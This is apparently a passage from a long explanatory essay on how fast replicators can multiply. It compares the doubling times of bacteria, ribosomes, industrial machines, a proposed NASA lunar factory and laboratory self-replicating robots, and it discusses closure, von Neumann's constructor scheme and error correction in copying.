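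Even a cell whose food needed no processing would take 11 minutes to double, because half of its protein is in the constant part. Roads, roofs and offices would slow a factory in the same way.

### How much heat a replicator must release

Heat could also limit growth. The physicist Jeremy England calculated how much a dividing cell must release, starting from the fact that one bacterium often becomes two but two never turn back into one bacterium and its food. Thermodynamics requires a process this one-sided to produce entropy. If p(forward) is the probability that it happens in a given time and p(reverse) the probability that it undoes itself, then

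Δs ≥ ln [p(forward) / p(reverse)]

where Δs is the total entropy produced, in units of Boltzmann's constant k_B. Most of it comes from the heat released, divided by k_B T.

England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, applied this to *E. coli*. Nobody can measure the chance that a cell falls apart into its original food, so he used the chance of a more likely event, that all of the cell's 1.6 billion peptide bonds, which link the amino acids in proteins, break by themselves. Given that one such bond lasts about 600 years, he calculated that a cell dividing every 20 minutes must release at least 42 k_B T of heat per peptide bond. Real cells release about 220 k_B T per bond, which is less than six times the minimum and amounts to about 5 megajoules per kilogram of dry cells for each division.

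The estimate depends heavily on how unlikely the reversal is. In England's 2012 preprint, the minimum heat release was about 75 k_B T per bond, so *E. coli* released less than three times the minimum. He later revised the calculation for the cell falling apart.

A factor of six in heat doesn't mean that *E. coli* could divide six times faster. For a simple replicator that copies itself at rate g and decays back into its feedstock at rate δ, England's formula becomes

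Δs ≥ ln (g / δ)

If the replicator copies itself a thousand times faster while its decay rate δ stays the same, the minimum rises by only ln 1,000, or 6.9. If it also decays a thousand times faster, the minimum doesn't change. A fixed amount of heat therefore doesn't limit how short the doubling time can be. England writes that *E. coli* might grow dramatically faster with the same heat, and that the speed of its chemical reactions is probably a much tighter limit. MIT News suggests engineers might want such bacteria and calls them theoretically possible, but this means only that the second law of thermodynamics doesn't forbid them.

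Even this limited result is disputed. Ruelle (2015), in *Biology and nonequilibrium*, derived England's general relation between entropy and reversibility differently and considered it sound. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, also accepts the general relation, but argues that it can't connect heat to the growth and death rates of a population.

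His argument starts with a molecule X that copies itself from a raw material A:

X + A ⇌ 2X

The reverse of this reaction needs two copies of X to meet, so its rate rises with the square of their number. England's formula assumes that each copy decays at a rate that doesn't depend on how many others there are. X could also turn back into A on its own, but if that were the main way copies disappeared, thermodynamics would require most new copies to form directly from A, without help from an existing X, so the molecule would not be replicating itself.

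Real replicators usually decay into something other than their original feedstock. Dead *E. coli* cells, for example, don't turn back into sugar and oxygen. Kolchinsky put the *E. coli* death rate, about 5 in 10,000 per generation, into England's formula and got a minimum of 7.6 k_B T for a whole cell, less than the energy from one molecule of ATP. The cell produces tens of billions of times as much entropy, so the formula gives no useful limit here.

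Kolchinsky also found a problem with England's other example, an RNA molecule that copies itself in an hour. England assumed that copying reverses more slowly than water breaks RNA, which takes about four years per bond. But pyrophosphate, a by-product of the copying, can undo the bonds, and at high enough concentrations it has done so at about one a minute. Kolchinsky's objections are convincing, and in any case neither physicist's work gives a minimum doubling time for a cell or a machine.

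### An aluminium pot

Factory machines take much longer than ribosomes to process their own mass. Binder's design for a fast-growing solar power system includes a detailed example, the pot in which a smelter makes aluminium. The pot passes electricity through ore dissolved in molten salt. Binder's version is light and would last only a year.

| Part of the pot | Mass (tonnes) | Energy to make it (gigajoules) |
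|---|---|---|
| Concrete pad | 86.4 | 71 |
| Carbon blocks | 44.9 | 1,570 |
| Steel shell and fittings | 27.0 | 360 |
| Firebrick lining | 24.7 | 74 |
| Molten salt | 14.0 | 210 |
| Aluminium conductors | 4.3 | 327 |
| Other electrical parts | 0.5 | 22 |
| Total | 202 | 2,630 |

The pot produces 810 tonnes of aluminium a year, so it takes 91 days to turn out its own mass. But it needs only 16 days to turn out aluminium that took as much energy to make as the pot did. The difference arises because the pot is mostly cheap material. Concrete and brick are 55 per cent of its mass but less than 6 per cent of its energy. On average, a kilogram of pot takes 13 megajoules to make, while a kilogram of aluminium takes 76. The two times are related by

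T(energy) = T(mass) × e(machine) / e(product)

where e is the energy needed to make a kilogram. For the pot, this is 91 × 13/76, or 16 days.

Neither time measures how fast pots could multiply. A new pot needs only 4.3 tonnes of aluminium, which an existing pot makes in less than two days. The rest of the time depends on how quickly other plants can supply carbon, steel, brick and concrete. Binder uses the 16-day figure to work out how much the smelter adds to the energy a growing power system requires. The equivalent figure for today's aluminium industry is 38 days.

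### Presses, printers, machine tools and chip plants

A moulding press, which squeezes melted plastic into a mould, is faster for its weight than the pot. A seven-tonne press that makes 200 grams of parts every 30 seconds would turn out its own mass in 12 days. Freitas and Merkle give an effective replication time of one to three months for 200–500 kilogram "solid printers", an early name for 3D printers. They put "replication" in quotation marks, and the printers need people or other machines to supply electronics and assemble the parts.

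For machine tools, Binder's figures are more useful than a comparison by mass because they compare an industry's output with its own needs. If robots did all the work and factories ran around the clock, the US machine-tool industry would need about 29 days' output to supply the machine tools that it and its suppliers would need to double its capacity. The corresponding figures are 19 days for machine shops and 18 for steelmakers.

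Mass is a particularly poor guide for chip plants, because building a second plant doesn't take the first plant's weight in chips. A plant that weighed 100,000 tonnes and processed 50,000 silicon wafers a month, each weighing 130 grams, would take about 1,300 years to turn out its own mass. Measured by energy instead, Binder's figure is 235 days for today's semiconductor industry and 151 days for his lighter design of a plant that makes power-switching devices.

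| Machine or industry | Time | What the time compares |
|---|---|---|
| Ribosome | 19 minutes | Mass |
| Moulding press | 12 days | Mass, with the assumptions above |
| Aluminium pot | 16 days | Energy |
| Machine-tool industry | 29 days | Machine tools needed to double capacity |
| Industrial 3D printer | 1–3 months | Effective replication time |
| Aluminium pot | 91 days | Mass |
| Semiconductor industry | 235 days | Energy |
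| Chip plant | 1,300 years | Mass, with the assumptions above |

### Replication time plotted against mass

Freitas and Merkle compared whole replicators rather than single machines, plotting their 126 species alongside nine artificial systems, some real and others only designs. The trend line is

t = 1.78 × 10⁷ × M^(1/4)

where t is in seconds and M in kilograms. A one-kilogram replicator on this line takes about seven months.

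Freitas and Merkle write that several proposals for large machines lie close to the line. The line's predictions match these proposals only roughly.

| Proposed replicator | Mass | Designers' estimate | Trend line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lackner and Wendt's desert robots, or "auxons" | 20 kg | 4.6 months | 14 months |
| NASA's lunar factory | 100 tonnes | 1 year | 10 years |
| Freitas's replicating space probe | 443 tonnes | 54 years | 15 years |

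A tenfold difference looks small on a graph that covers nearly 20 orders of magnitude in mass, but it could mean that an economy doubles in five weeks instead of a year. The estimates are also for machines that nobody has built, so they can't confirm that real machines follow the biological trend.

The Merkle–Freitas assembler would copy itself in 12 days, which is at least a thousand times slower than the line predicts. Freitas and Merkle add that it would still replicate at least ten times faster than conventional industrial machinery. That claim holds if a machine shop takes a year to copy itself, but their own range for a machine shop or industrial park starts at months. The assembler would be only about two and a half times faster than a 3D printer that takes one month.

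Mass alone is a poor predictor of replication time. A small LEGO robot built by Suthakorn and Chirikjian copies itself much faster than the trend line predicts for its mass, because it only has to join a few ready-made parts. Freitas and Merkle list other influences on replication time, including the number of parts, how much processing the feedstock needs, and how much of the control happens outside the machine. They also say that nobody has yet worked out which scaling laws apply to mechanical replicators.

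### Where the gap between cells and factories arises

*E. coli* doubles in 20 minutes. With existing production methods and no construction delays, Binder's automated economy would take about seven months, or 16,000 times as long. The two main possible causes of this gap are that factory machines are slow to make more of their own kind and that an economy has to make many more kinds of machine than a cell does.

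Ribosomes could make their own proteins in eight minutes, while the machine-tool industry would need 29 days to supply its own tools, about 5,000 times as long. This difference accounts for most of the gap in doubling time. The comparison is rough because one figure is based on amino acids and the other on dollars. But the other industries in Binder's list take from 10 to 41 days, so choosing a different one wouldn't change the result much.

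The rest comes from what each machine must make for others. *E. coli* takes about three and a half times as long to double as its ribosomes would alone, because the ribosomes must also make the cell's other proteins. The automated economy takes about 11 times as long as the machine-tool industry would if it supplied only itself. In a simplified economy of ten equal-sized industries, each might need 30 days' output from every one of the ten, including itself, to double. Each industry would then spend 30 days supplying itself and 270 supplying the others, so doubling would take 300 days instead of the 30 it would take if each supplied only itself.

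Starting from raw materials explains much less of the gap than we might expect. *E. coli* takes about 50 minutes to double when it has to make its own amino acids, and the fastest cyanobacteria take 1.5 hours when they start with light and carbon dioxide. Doing almost everything themselves therefore slows cells by a factor of only about five.

Comparing the ribosome with the moulding press suggests that factory machines are slow because each cycle takes so long. Each amino acid is about one 23,000th of the ribosome's mass, and each batch of plastic is one 35,000th of the press's mass, so the two machines handle similar loads for their weight. But the ribosome adds 20 amino acids a second, while the press takes 30 seconds per batch, so the ribosome completes 600 cycles in the time the press takes to complete one.

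The press spends part of each cycle cooling the plastic. Cooling time rises with the square of thickness, so a part with walls half as thick cools in a quarter of the time. It also weighs half as much, so the press could at best produce twice the mass per hour. Smaller machines have thinner parts to cool and shorter distances to move, so shrinking a machine could close some of the gap. Making a full-sized press open and close faster would help less, because the plastic would still need time to set.

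## How much of itself any machine has yet copied

A moulding press makes none of its own steel, and only about 2 per cent of an aluminium smelting pot's mass is aluminium, the metal it produces. Since the 1950s engineers have tried to get much closer to complete copying. Some designed factories that would make every part of themselves, and others built robots that assemble copies from parts made elsewhere. One of these robots copied itself in two and a half minutes, about four times faster than *V. natriegens* divides at its peak. But its feedstock was finished robot modules containing motors and computers, so we learn little from its speed unless we also know its closure, which measures how much of the copying it did.

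### What closure counts

Freitas and Merkle divide closure into matter, energy and information. A factory has matter closure if it can make and assemble all its own parts, energy closure if it can power that work, and information closure if it can direct the work itself. A solar-powered factory that people run by remote control could have matter and energy closure without information closure. Freitas and Merkle would still call it self-replicating, because it makes all its own structure. But the lack of information closure limits growth, because such factories can't multiply faster than people train operators for them.

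Closure also depends on the product. Freitas and Merkle describe Ford's River Rouge works near Detroit, which took in ore, coal, limestone and rubber and made nearly every part of a car. It had almost complete closure for cars, but it didn't make blast furnaces or rolling mills, so it couldn't have produced a second River Rouge.

A factory that tries to make all its own parts may find that the list keeps growing, because each new part can require new machines, which have parts of their own. Freitas and Zachary (1981), who worked on NASA's lunar factory study, give a test for whether the list ends. Suppose a factory starts with P kinds of part, and making each kind requires on average λ further kinds that aren't yet on the list. The total is

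P(1 + λ + λ² + …) = P / (1 − λ)

if λ is less than 1. A factory with 1,000 kinds of part would end up with 2,000 if λ is 0.5 and 10,000 if λ is 0.9. If λ is 1 or more, the list never ends. Existing industry shows that some list ends, but Freitas and Zachary write that nobody knows how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be.

The factory must make every kind of part, make enough of each, and make them fast enough. The NASA team called the last two requirements quantitative closure and throughput closure.

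A closure percentage means little unless we know what it measures. An imaginary 100-kilogram robot, for example, makes its own frame, casing and gears but has to buy the rest.

| Parts | Mass | Kinds of part | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame, casing and gears (made by the robot) | 95 kg | 60 | $2,000 |
| Motors and bearings (bought) | 4 kg | 40 | $3,000 |
| Electronics (bought) | 1 kg | 100 | $5,000 |
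| Share the robot makes | 95% | 30% | 20% |

Mass is the right measure for someone paying to launch the parts into space. Freitas and Merkle quote an engineer's calculation that 96 per cent closure would cut the material shipped to the Moon by a factor of 25. Price is a better guide to how much work the robot leaves to others, since a few ounces of microchips can take many tons of equipment to make.

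### Growth at 95 per cent closure

Suppose these robots could double every month if they never ran short of bought parts, and their suppliers can deliver 500 kilograms of motors, bearings and electronics a month. Each new robot needs 5 kilograms, so the suppliers can support 100 new robots a month. If N is the number of robots, r their unrestricted growth rate, s the monthly supply and m the bought mass in each robot, then

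dN/dt = the smaller of rN and s/m

One robot becomes 144 in a little over seven months. By then the robots are using everything the suppliers can deliver, and their number rises by only 100 a month. After a year there are about 630 robots, instead of the 4,096 that doubling every month would have produced. At 100 a month, a stock of 1,000 takes ten months to double, and a stock of 10,000 takes more than eight years.

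Raising closure to 99 per cent would cut the bought mass to 1 kilogram per robot, so the same suppliers could support 500 new robots a month. Robots that double monthly would use up the extra supply in log₂ 5, or about 2.3, months. In general, cutting the bought share by a factor of k allows only log₂ k more doublings before the shortage returns.

If suppliers expanded by 7 per cent a year, the robots would eventually double only every ten years, however quickly they could assemble one another. Estimates for a whole automated economy avoid this problem by counting the suppliers as part of the replicator.

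Designers can also replace the bought parts with cruder ones that the robots can make, such as vacuum tubes instead of chips. These might make each robot slower or heavier, but the robots could keep multiplying.

### Von Neumann's answer to infinite regress

People once doubted that a machine could copy itself completely even in principle. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, set out a common objection. To copy itself, a machine needs a description of itself. The description is part of the machine, so it must include a description of the description, and so on forever. If the rest of the machine takes M bits to describe, a complete description would need a length L that satisfies

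L = M + L

which no finite L can do.

Von Neumann avoided this by having the machine use its instructions in two ways. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the components of his scheme. A constructor, A, builds whatever a blueprint describes. A copier, B, duplicates any blueprint without interpreting it. A controller, C, controls when the other two work. The blueprint describes A, B and C but not itself, so it is only M bits long.

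The controller first has the copier duplicate the blueprint, then has the constructor use it to build a new constructor, copier and controller from loose parts. Finally, it gives the new machine a copy of the blueprint and switches the machine on. The offspring then has everything it needs to repeat the process. The blueprint doesn't have to describe itself, because the copier can duplicate it without interpreting it.

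*Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) gives a compact version. Let (A, d_X) → X mean that machine A builds machine X when given its description, d_X. A machine D that combines the constructor and the copier can build X and also hand it the description:

(D, d_X) → (X, d_X)

Since X can be any machine, it can be D itself:

(D, d_D) → (D, d_D)

Cells divide the work of replication much as von Neumann's scheme does. Their ribosomes interpret genetic instructions to make proteins, while enzymes copy the DNA without interpreting it. Von Neumann worked out his scheme several years before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

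In von Neumann's "kinematic" version, the machine moves about in a sea of spare parts. It picks up a part, checks it against its instructions, throws it back if it is the wrong one, and joins the right parts together. He described this only informally. According to Freitas and Merkle, he used at least eight kinds of part, left the power supply for later, and died before he could finish the design. One estimate of the machine's size was hundreds of thousands or millions of parts. Another, which Freitas and Merkle report, was at least 32,000 parts with 150,000 bits of instructions.

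Stevens later simulated a complete machine of this type. It has 59,504 parts, of which 49,152 (83 per cent) store its instructions. The simulation shows that the scheme still works when parts have to move around and can't appear from nowhere.

The infinite regress is therefore no reason to think self-replication impossible. But von Neumann's scheme explains only how a machine could assemble a copy of itself, not how it would make bearings and motors from rock. As Freitas and Gilbreath point out, the sea of parts in his scheme supplies exactly what the machine needs.

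### NASA's lunar factory

In 1980, NASA studied how to supply that missing step. The study proposed landing a 100-ton "seed" on the Moon, with robots to mine the soil and melt it into paving slabs. Chemical plants would extract useful elements, and workshops would cast, cut and assemble the parts under a roof of solar panels.

The team assumed both the seed's mass of 100 tons and the study's often-quoted replication time of one year, as Freitas and Merkle confirm. Freitas and Zachary call the year a "trial" value. The mass was about what NASA could plausibly launch and was similar to the masses in earlier studies. The team then estimated what equipment and power the seed would need to make 100 tons of its own components a year, and found the results consistent with a 100-ton seed. This makes a year look plausible, but it doesn't rule out six months or five years.

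The design was so rough that its power estimates range from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts, with a nominal figure of 1.7. If the seed used 1.7 megawatts throughout the year, it would use about 540 megajoules per kilogram of its copy, seven times what Binder's design needs to make a kilogram of aluminium. At the lowest and highest estimates, it would use about 150 and 3,600 megajoules per kilogram.

Freitas and Zachary's calculation of materials closure is more informative. For each element n, they compute

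R_n = O_n / (E_n I_n)

where O_n is the element's share of the factory's mass, I_n its share of the lunar soil, and E_n the fraction that the chemical plant recovers. R_n is the number of kilograms of soil that must go through the plant to supply that element for one kilogram of factory. An element that makes up 0.1 per cent of the factory but 0.001 per cent of the soil requires 108 kilograms if the plant recovers 93 per cent of it. The same soil also yields the other elements, so the element with the largest R_n determines how much the robots must dig.

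| Composition of the factory | Number of elements | Soil per kilogram of factory | Soil for a 100-ton copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to US industry | 84 | 2,984 kg | 298,000 tons |
| The main non-fuel materials Americans use | 28 | 1,631 kg | 163,000 tons |
| The NASA team's design | 18 | 45 kg | 4,500 tons |

In all three cases, the factory could get more than 90 per cent of its materials from 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory. Getting the last few per cent would mean digging ten to ten thousand times as much soil. Freitas and Zachary therefore suggest importing 5 to 10 per cent of the factory's mass from Earth, or designing the factory to avoid rare elements. The NASA team chose to avoid them and reached full materials closure on paper.

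That result covers only chemical elements. A factory with enough silicon and aluminium still has to turn them into chips and motors, and proving that it can would require a complete inventory of its parts. The team included a chip plant, with an estimated mass of seven tons and a power use of about 20 kilowatts. Nobody has tested whether a plant that small could supply the whole factory.

### From wooden blocks to robot cubes

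The machines people have built start with materials that are much closer to finished. In the late 1950s the geneticist Lionel Penrose and his son Roger made wooden blocks that could hook together in pairs. Loose blocks in a tray stay separate when someone shakes the tray. If the tray also contains a hooked pair, the pair tilts neighbouring blocks so that they hook together in the same arrangement. The blocks copy only the arrangement, and a person supplies the blocks and the energy.

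Industry came closer to making robots with robots, though with many more people. Freitas and Zachary describe a factory that the Japanese company Fujitsu Fanuc planned to open in late 1980, where robots would make other robots with about 100 supervisors. The company hoped to raise annual output from $70 million to $300 million in five years, with 200 workers. That would double output every 2.4 years, but it was only a plan, and it depended on customers and investors as well as robots. The factory's products, robots and electronics, are also only part of what it would take to build another factory.

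Small laboratory robots did better at copying themselves without help. *An autonomous self-replicating robotic system* (Suthakorn, Cushing and Chirikjian, 2003) described a LEGO robot that copied itself without an operator, unlike the team's earlier remote-controlled versions. According to Freitas and Merkle, the robot had four parts: a controller, a left tread, a right tread and a gripper with sensors. It collected ready-made versions of these parts and joined them within minutes.

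Suthakorn and Chirikjian, who designed the robot, wrote that a truly self-replicating robot would have to assemble all its subsystems from the most fundamental components. Lee and Chirikjian (2007) came closer with a robot that assembled a working copy of itself from six simpler subsystems.

The fastest of these robots, described in *Self-reproducing machines* (Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams, 2005), is a stack of four fist-sized cubes. Each cube can swivel along a diagonal and, as Weiss reported in *Science News*, contains a microprocessor, a motor and electromagnets. The stack bends over to pick up new cubes from "feeding" stations and piles them beside itself, with help from the half-built copy. Live Science's *New Robots Clone Themselves* gives the copying time as two and a half minutes, or less than 40 seconds a cube. The researchers placed the cubes at the stations, and the robot drew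 its power from plates in the floor.

We can roughly estimate how much of the work the robot did. Suppose it drew 50 watts while copying itself and the copy weighed two kilograms. Copying would take 7.5 kilojoules. If making the cubes took 100 megajoules per kilogram, the factories that supplied them used about 27,000 times as much energy as the robot did.

Hod Lipson, who led the research, told The Engineer that self-replication is a continuum rather than something a machine either does or doesn't do. The cube robot is near the easy end of that continuum.

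### Printers and frog cells

Unlike the module robots, RepRap, a 3D printer that Adrian Bowyer started at the University of Bath, shapes raw material into parts. In 2008 one printer produced the plastic parts for another. These made up about half of the machine's components, not counting nuts and bolts, but a much smaller share by price. People bought the motors, electronics and metal rods and assembled the printer.

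Printing the parts took days. The Czech company Prusa Research later used hundreds of its own printers to make plastic parts for new ones, so partial self-copying can be commercially worthwhile. The number of new printers still depended on how many motors and circuit boards the company could buy and how many workers it had for assembly.

Xenobots are small clusters of living frog cells that biologists shape and place in a dish. Brown's *AI-designed Xenobots reveal entirely new form of biological self-replication* describes how teams at the University of Vermont, Tufts and Harvard got them to reproduce. As the clusters swim, they push loose frog cells into piles, and a large enough pile becomes a new swimming cluster in about five days. The process usually stopped after one or two generations, but a computer-designed, C-shaped parent extended it to as many as four.

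Xenobot replication is close to von Neumann's machine in a sea of parts, except that the parts are alive. Each loose cell already contains its own ribosomes, genes and food reserves, and it sticks to its neighbours without help. The xenobot gathers the cells, but the frog that produced them did nearly all the manufacturing. Five days is therefore no better a guide to machine doubling times than the cube robot's two and a half minutes.

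### Robots that assemble robots since 2022

In *Self-replicating hierarchical modular robotic swarms* (2022), Abdel-Rahman, Cameron and colleagues at MIT designed robots made of the same hollow blocks that the robots build with. They wanted a robot to be able to build others to help it. They calculated that the time one robot takes to build a cube grows with the fourth power of the cube's width, but only with the third power if there are as many robots as the cube is blocks wide. For a cube 64 blocks wide, 64 robots could finish up to 64 times faster than one, not counting the time needed to make them.

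The 2022 robots didn't achieve this in hardware. Two years later, Smith, Abdel-Rahman and Gershenfeld explained in *Self-Reconfigurable Robots for Collaborative Discrete Lattice Assembly* that the magnets holding the robots together were too weak for self-reproduction. Their new robot instead uses solder, which a small heater melts. One robot assembled a second from eight modules, and the two then built a small beam together.

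Each solder joint takes about six minutes to melt and cool. A chain of eight modules needs seven joints, so soldering alone would take at least 42 minutes. People fed in the modules by hand and connected the new robot's power, and a central computer planned the movements. In 2022, MIT News had reported that a fully autonomous version was still years away.

Later projects have added abilities, but their machines don't make a larger share of their own parts. *Robot Metabolism* (2024) describes robots that grow and repair themselves by picking up more of the magnetic rods they are made of, but a person controlled them in every physical experiment.

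*Robotic Budding* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) describes robots at Columbia University that copy themselves from three or five identical modules. Each module holds a battery, a microcontroller, two motors and ten magnets. An operator steers the parent robot to one loose module after another. The modules then fold into a second robot, which breaks away through a programmed series of movements.

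Because the modules carry batteries, these robots don't need the powered floor or feeding stations of the 2005 cubes. But Zhang and colleagues report only one success with each shape and give no times. They haven't tested whether an offspring can make another robot. The operator also decides when two modules have joined properly, so the robots have less information closure than the LEGO robot of 2003.

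| Machine | What it copied | Feedstock | Time | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penrose's blocks, 1950s | Arrangement of two blocks | Finished blocks | A few shakes | Shaking the tray |
| LEGO robot, 2003 | Robot with four parts | Finished subsystems | Minutes | Supplying parts at set places |
| Cube robot, 2005 | Stack of four cubes | Cubes with motors and computers | 2.5 minutes | Supplying cubes and power |
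| RepRap, 2008 | About half its parts, without fasteners | Plastic filament | Days | Buying the other parts, assembly |
| Xenobots, 2021 | Cluster of cells | Living frog cells | About 5 days | Supplying cells |
| MIT robot, 2024 | Robot with eight modules | Finished modules | At least 42 minutes | Feeding modules, connecting power |
| Columbia robots, 2026 | Robots with three or five modules | Finished modules | Not reported | Steering, checking joints |

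The only machines that have copied themselves in minutes so far started with finished parts. RepRap, the only machine here that made parts from a simple material, took days to make half of its own. The Merkle–Freitas assembler and the lunar factory would start with even simpler materials, but neither has been built.

The comparison is rough because a printer and a stack of cubes differ in more than their feedstock. Nobody has run the same machine on finished modules and then on metal and plastic to measure how much it slows down.

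### Cells on the same scale

*E. coli* still grows about a third as fast on glucose and mineral salts as it does in rich broth, even though it then makes all its own amino acids, vitamins, fats, DNA and proteins, including every enzyme it uses to make them. It has nearly complete closure, meaning that it makes almost all of its own parts, whether we count them by mass or by kind.

No machine comes close to copying as much of itself as quickly as a living cell does, although a factory that makes both motors and chips has no tool as versatile as the ribosome.

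Simplifying a replicator can slow it down. Researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute and their colleagues made the cell JCVI-syn3A by stripping a small bacterium's genome down to 493 genes, about a ninth as many as *E. coli* has. It takes nearly two hours to double, although its growth medium supplies amino acids, vitamins, fats and the building blocks of DNA. An earlier version with about 900 genes doubled in roughly an hour. Some of the discarded genes helped the cell grow, though they weren't essential for life. Designers who reduce a factory to the fewest possible machines could lose speed in the same way.

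Cell-free systems are simpler still. One, called PURE, is a mixture of ribosomes, small molecules and a few dozen purified proteins, and it makes whatever protein the added DNA encodes. In 2020 a group in Lausanne tested whether such a mixture could replace some of its own proteins. They repeatedly swapped part of the liquid in tiny reactors for a fresh supply that lacked the proteins they were testing, and the mixture kept working for more than a day.

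If each dilution replaces a fifth of the liquid, only 0.8²⁰, or about 1 per cent, of the original proteins remain after 20 dilutions, so a mixture that still works must have made replacements. It made them from amino acids, a much simpler feedstock than finished robot modules. But the researchers supplied ribosomes and most of the other ingredients, and the mixture didn't grow, so it has no doubling time.

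### Demonstrations that would change the debate

We would learn more about industrial growth from a robot that wound its own motors from wire, even if it were slower, than from one that stacked its modules in ten seconds instead of two and a half minutes. Faster stacking would teach us almost nothing new, because people had to supply every robot in the table with either its motors or something equally complex. Making electronics would be a harder step than making motors.

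The Lausanne test would suit machines well. Researchers would publish a list of everything that goes into the workshop, let the machines copy themselves for several generations, and remove the originals. Any part that the system couldn't make would soon run out. They would also have to record the hours people spent on repairs and assembly, because human labor can hide a gap in closure as easily as bought chips can.

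The most useful result would be how the doubling time changes as one system makes more of its own parts. Suppose a workshop doubles in two weeks when it buys its motors and controllers. If it took ten weeks when it made them from wire, sheet metal and simple chemicals, that fivefold slowdown would be about the same as the one between bacteria in broth and cyanobacteria. This would support the view that industry could double much faster than once a year, although mines and power stations would still have to grow as fast. If it took ten years, bought parts would explain nearly all of the workshop's speed, and a doubling time of a year for the whole economy would look harder to reach.

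The size of the workshop would also matter. If 100 tons of equipment could make all its own parts, a company could start a self-copying industry almost anywhere and test many designs. If making all the parts takes thousands of factories, growth has to start from existing industry, and engineers may get only a few chances to redesign it while it doubles.

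## Copying errors and quality control

Researchers could let a workshop copy itself for several generations to learn which parts it can't make and whether the copies get worse. The need for accuracy might limit growth, because checking and correcting each copy takes time, energy and equipment.

An error in a machine's instructions passes to every descendant, while a defect in the machine itself, such as a cracked gear, usually harms only that machine. However, a badly made lathe can pass its faults on to the parts it cuts.

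### How cells copy DNA

The enzymes that copy DNA, called polymerases, add about one wrong letter in every 10,000 to 100,000, according to *Fidelity of DNA replication*. Many of them can also proofread, or cut out a wrong letter they have just added, which makes errors 100 to 1,000 times rarer. Other enzymes then repair mismatched letters in the finished DNA.

A human cell adds 12.8 billion nucleotides when it copies its genome. *Selective Inhibition of DNA Polymerase Proofreading* estimates that polymerases alone would make about 120,000 mistakes, and that proofreading reduces this to about 1,280 and repair to about one. Proofreading uses much less energy than repair.

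*E. coli* makes about one error per 10 billion letters when it copies its DNA, according to *Thermodynamic cost, speed, fluctuations, and error reduction of biological copy machines* (2020). At that rate, about one new cell in 2,200 has a new mistake in its 4.6 million letters.

### Paying for accuracy with energy and time

A polymerase tells right letters from wrong ones partly by how strongly they bind. If the right letter binds more strongly by an energy Δ, then at equilibrium the ratio of wrong letters to right ones is

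ε₀ = e^(−Δ/k_BT)

*A minimal scenario for the origin of non-equilibrium order* (Ravasio, Husain and colleagues, 2024) puts this ratio at 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 for DNA.

In 1974 the physicist John Hopfield showed how an enzyme could make fewer errors by using the same energy difference twice, a process called kinetic proofreading. A wrong molecule that binds to the enzyme usually falls off. The enzyme then uses a fuel molecule to move to a second state, where any molecule still bound has another chance to fall off before the enzyme attaches it permanently. If each check lets through one wrong molecule for every 100 right ones, the two together let through one for every 10,000. If the smallest possible error with one check is ε₀, the smallest with two is therefore ε₀², as *An energy-speed-accuracy relation in complex networks for biological discrimination* (2017) explains. Without the fuel, molecules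 could enter and leave the second state freely, and the smallest possible error would return to ε₀.

The right molecules sometimes fall off at the second check too, which wastes the fuel. If half of them do, the enzyme needs two attempts per letter on average, which takes about twice the time and fuel. *Thermodynamics of accuracy in kinetic proofreading* (2015) finds that, in Hopfield's model, both time and fuel use grow without limit as the error rate approaches its minimum.

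Ribosomes proofread in a similar way, using a fuel called GTP. *A recent intermezzo at the Ribosome Club* points out that the energy available from GTP limits their accuracy, even if they check each amino acid many times.

### When accuracy makes copying faster

Proofreading can also save time. After a polymerase adds a wrong letter, the end of the new strand sits badly, and the next letter can take up to 1,000 times as long to attach. Ravasio and colleagues write the time to copy L letters as

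T ≈ L(t + μτ)

where t is the normal time per letter, μ the error rate and τ the length of each stall.

Suppose each error stalls copying for as long as 1,000 normal steps. With one error in 100 letters, copying takes 11 times as long as it would without stalls. If proofreading makes each normal step take 20 per cent longer but cuts errors to one in 10,000 letters, copying takes only 1.3 times as long.

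In simulations by Ravasio and colleagues, polymerases selected only for speed evolved proofreading. The group also examined data on 213 variants of a real polymerase and found that the faster ones tended to make fewer errors. The data measure speed indirectly, through the number of DNA copies that each variant maintained in a cell, which also depends on how long the polymerase stays attached. *Science* published the work in February 2026, according to UChicago News' *UChicago scientists clock a driving factor in the evolution of error correction*.

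Cells grow fastest when their ribosomes have an intermediate level of accuracy. *D-stem mutation in an essential tRNA increases translation speed* reports that bacteria with unusually accurate ribosomes grow more slowly because they make protein more slowly. Error-prone ribosomes can also slow growth. In *The control of translational accuracy is a determinant of healthy ageing*, two yeast strains with such ribosomes grew at 72 and 61 per cent of the normal rate, so they took 39 and 64 per cent longer to double.

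### Eigen's error threshold

The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out in 1971 how many errors a set of instructions can survive. Suppose a genome has L letters and the chance of copying each one wrongly is u. The chance of a perfect copy is

Q = (1 − u)^L ≈ e^(−uL)

Suppose also that the original version makes σ copies for every one that a mutant makes. Only a share Q of the original's copies are perfect, so it keeps up with the mutants only if σQ is greater than 1. Taking logarithms gives

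uL < ln σ

If the original multiplies twice as fast as the mutants, it survives only if copying introduces fewer than 0.69 errors per copy on average. If it multiplies ten times as fast, the limit rises to only 2.3.

*E. coli* would make 46 errors per copy of its genome if it miscopied one letter in 100,000, and the genetic information would soon be lost. If proofreading made errors 100 times rarer, there would be 0.46 per copy, just under the limit at which selection can preserve a genome with a twofold advantage over mutated copies. With repair as well, there are about 0.0005 errors per copy.

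Past the threshold, mutants may go on multiplying even after the original instructions have disappeared. The equivalent in a factory would be machines that still copy themselves but no longer make what their owners want.

If every error were fatal, each division would leave 2Q living cells on average, and the doubling time would be

T = G × ln 2 / (ln 2 − uL)

where G is the time between divisions. For *E. coli*, this is only 0.07 per cent longer than with perfect copying.

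Machines can store their instructions as digital files, which are easier to check than DNA. A checksum is a short number that a computer calculates from a whole file. After copying the file, the computer calculates the checksum of the copy, and if the two numbers differ, it makes another copy. With a good 256-bit checksum, the chance of missing random damage is about one in 10⁷⁷. If one copy in 1,000 is damaged, replacing it adds 0.1 per cent to the copying time. The copier in von Neumann's scheme could run this test before passing on the blueprint, so the error threshold needn't limit machines in practice.

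A checksum can't find a mistake in the original design, however. Perfect copying would spread that mistake to every machine.

### Flawed proteins and flawed machines

If an object has n parts and each has a chance p of being defective, the share of flawless objects is

Y = (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

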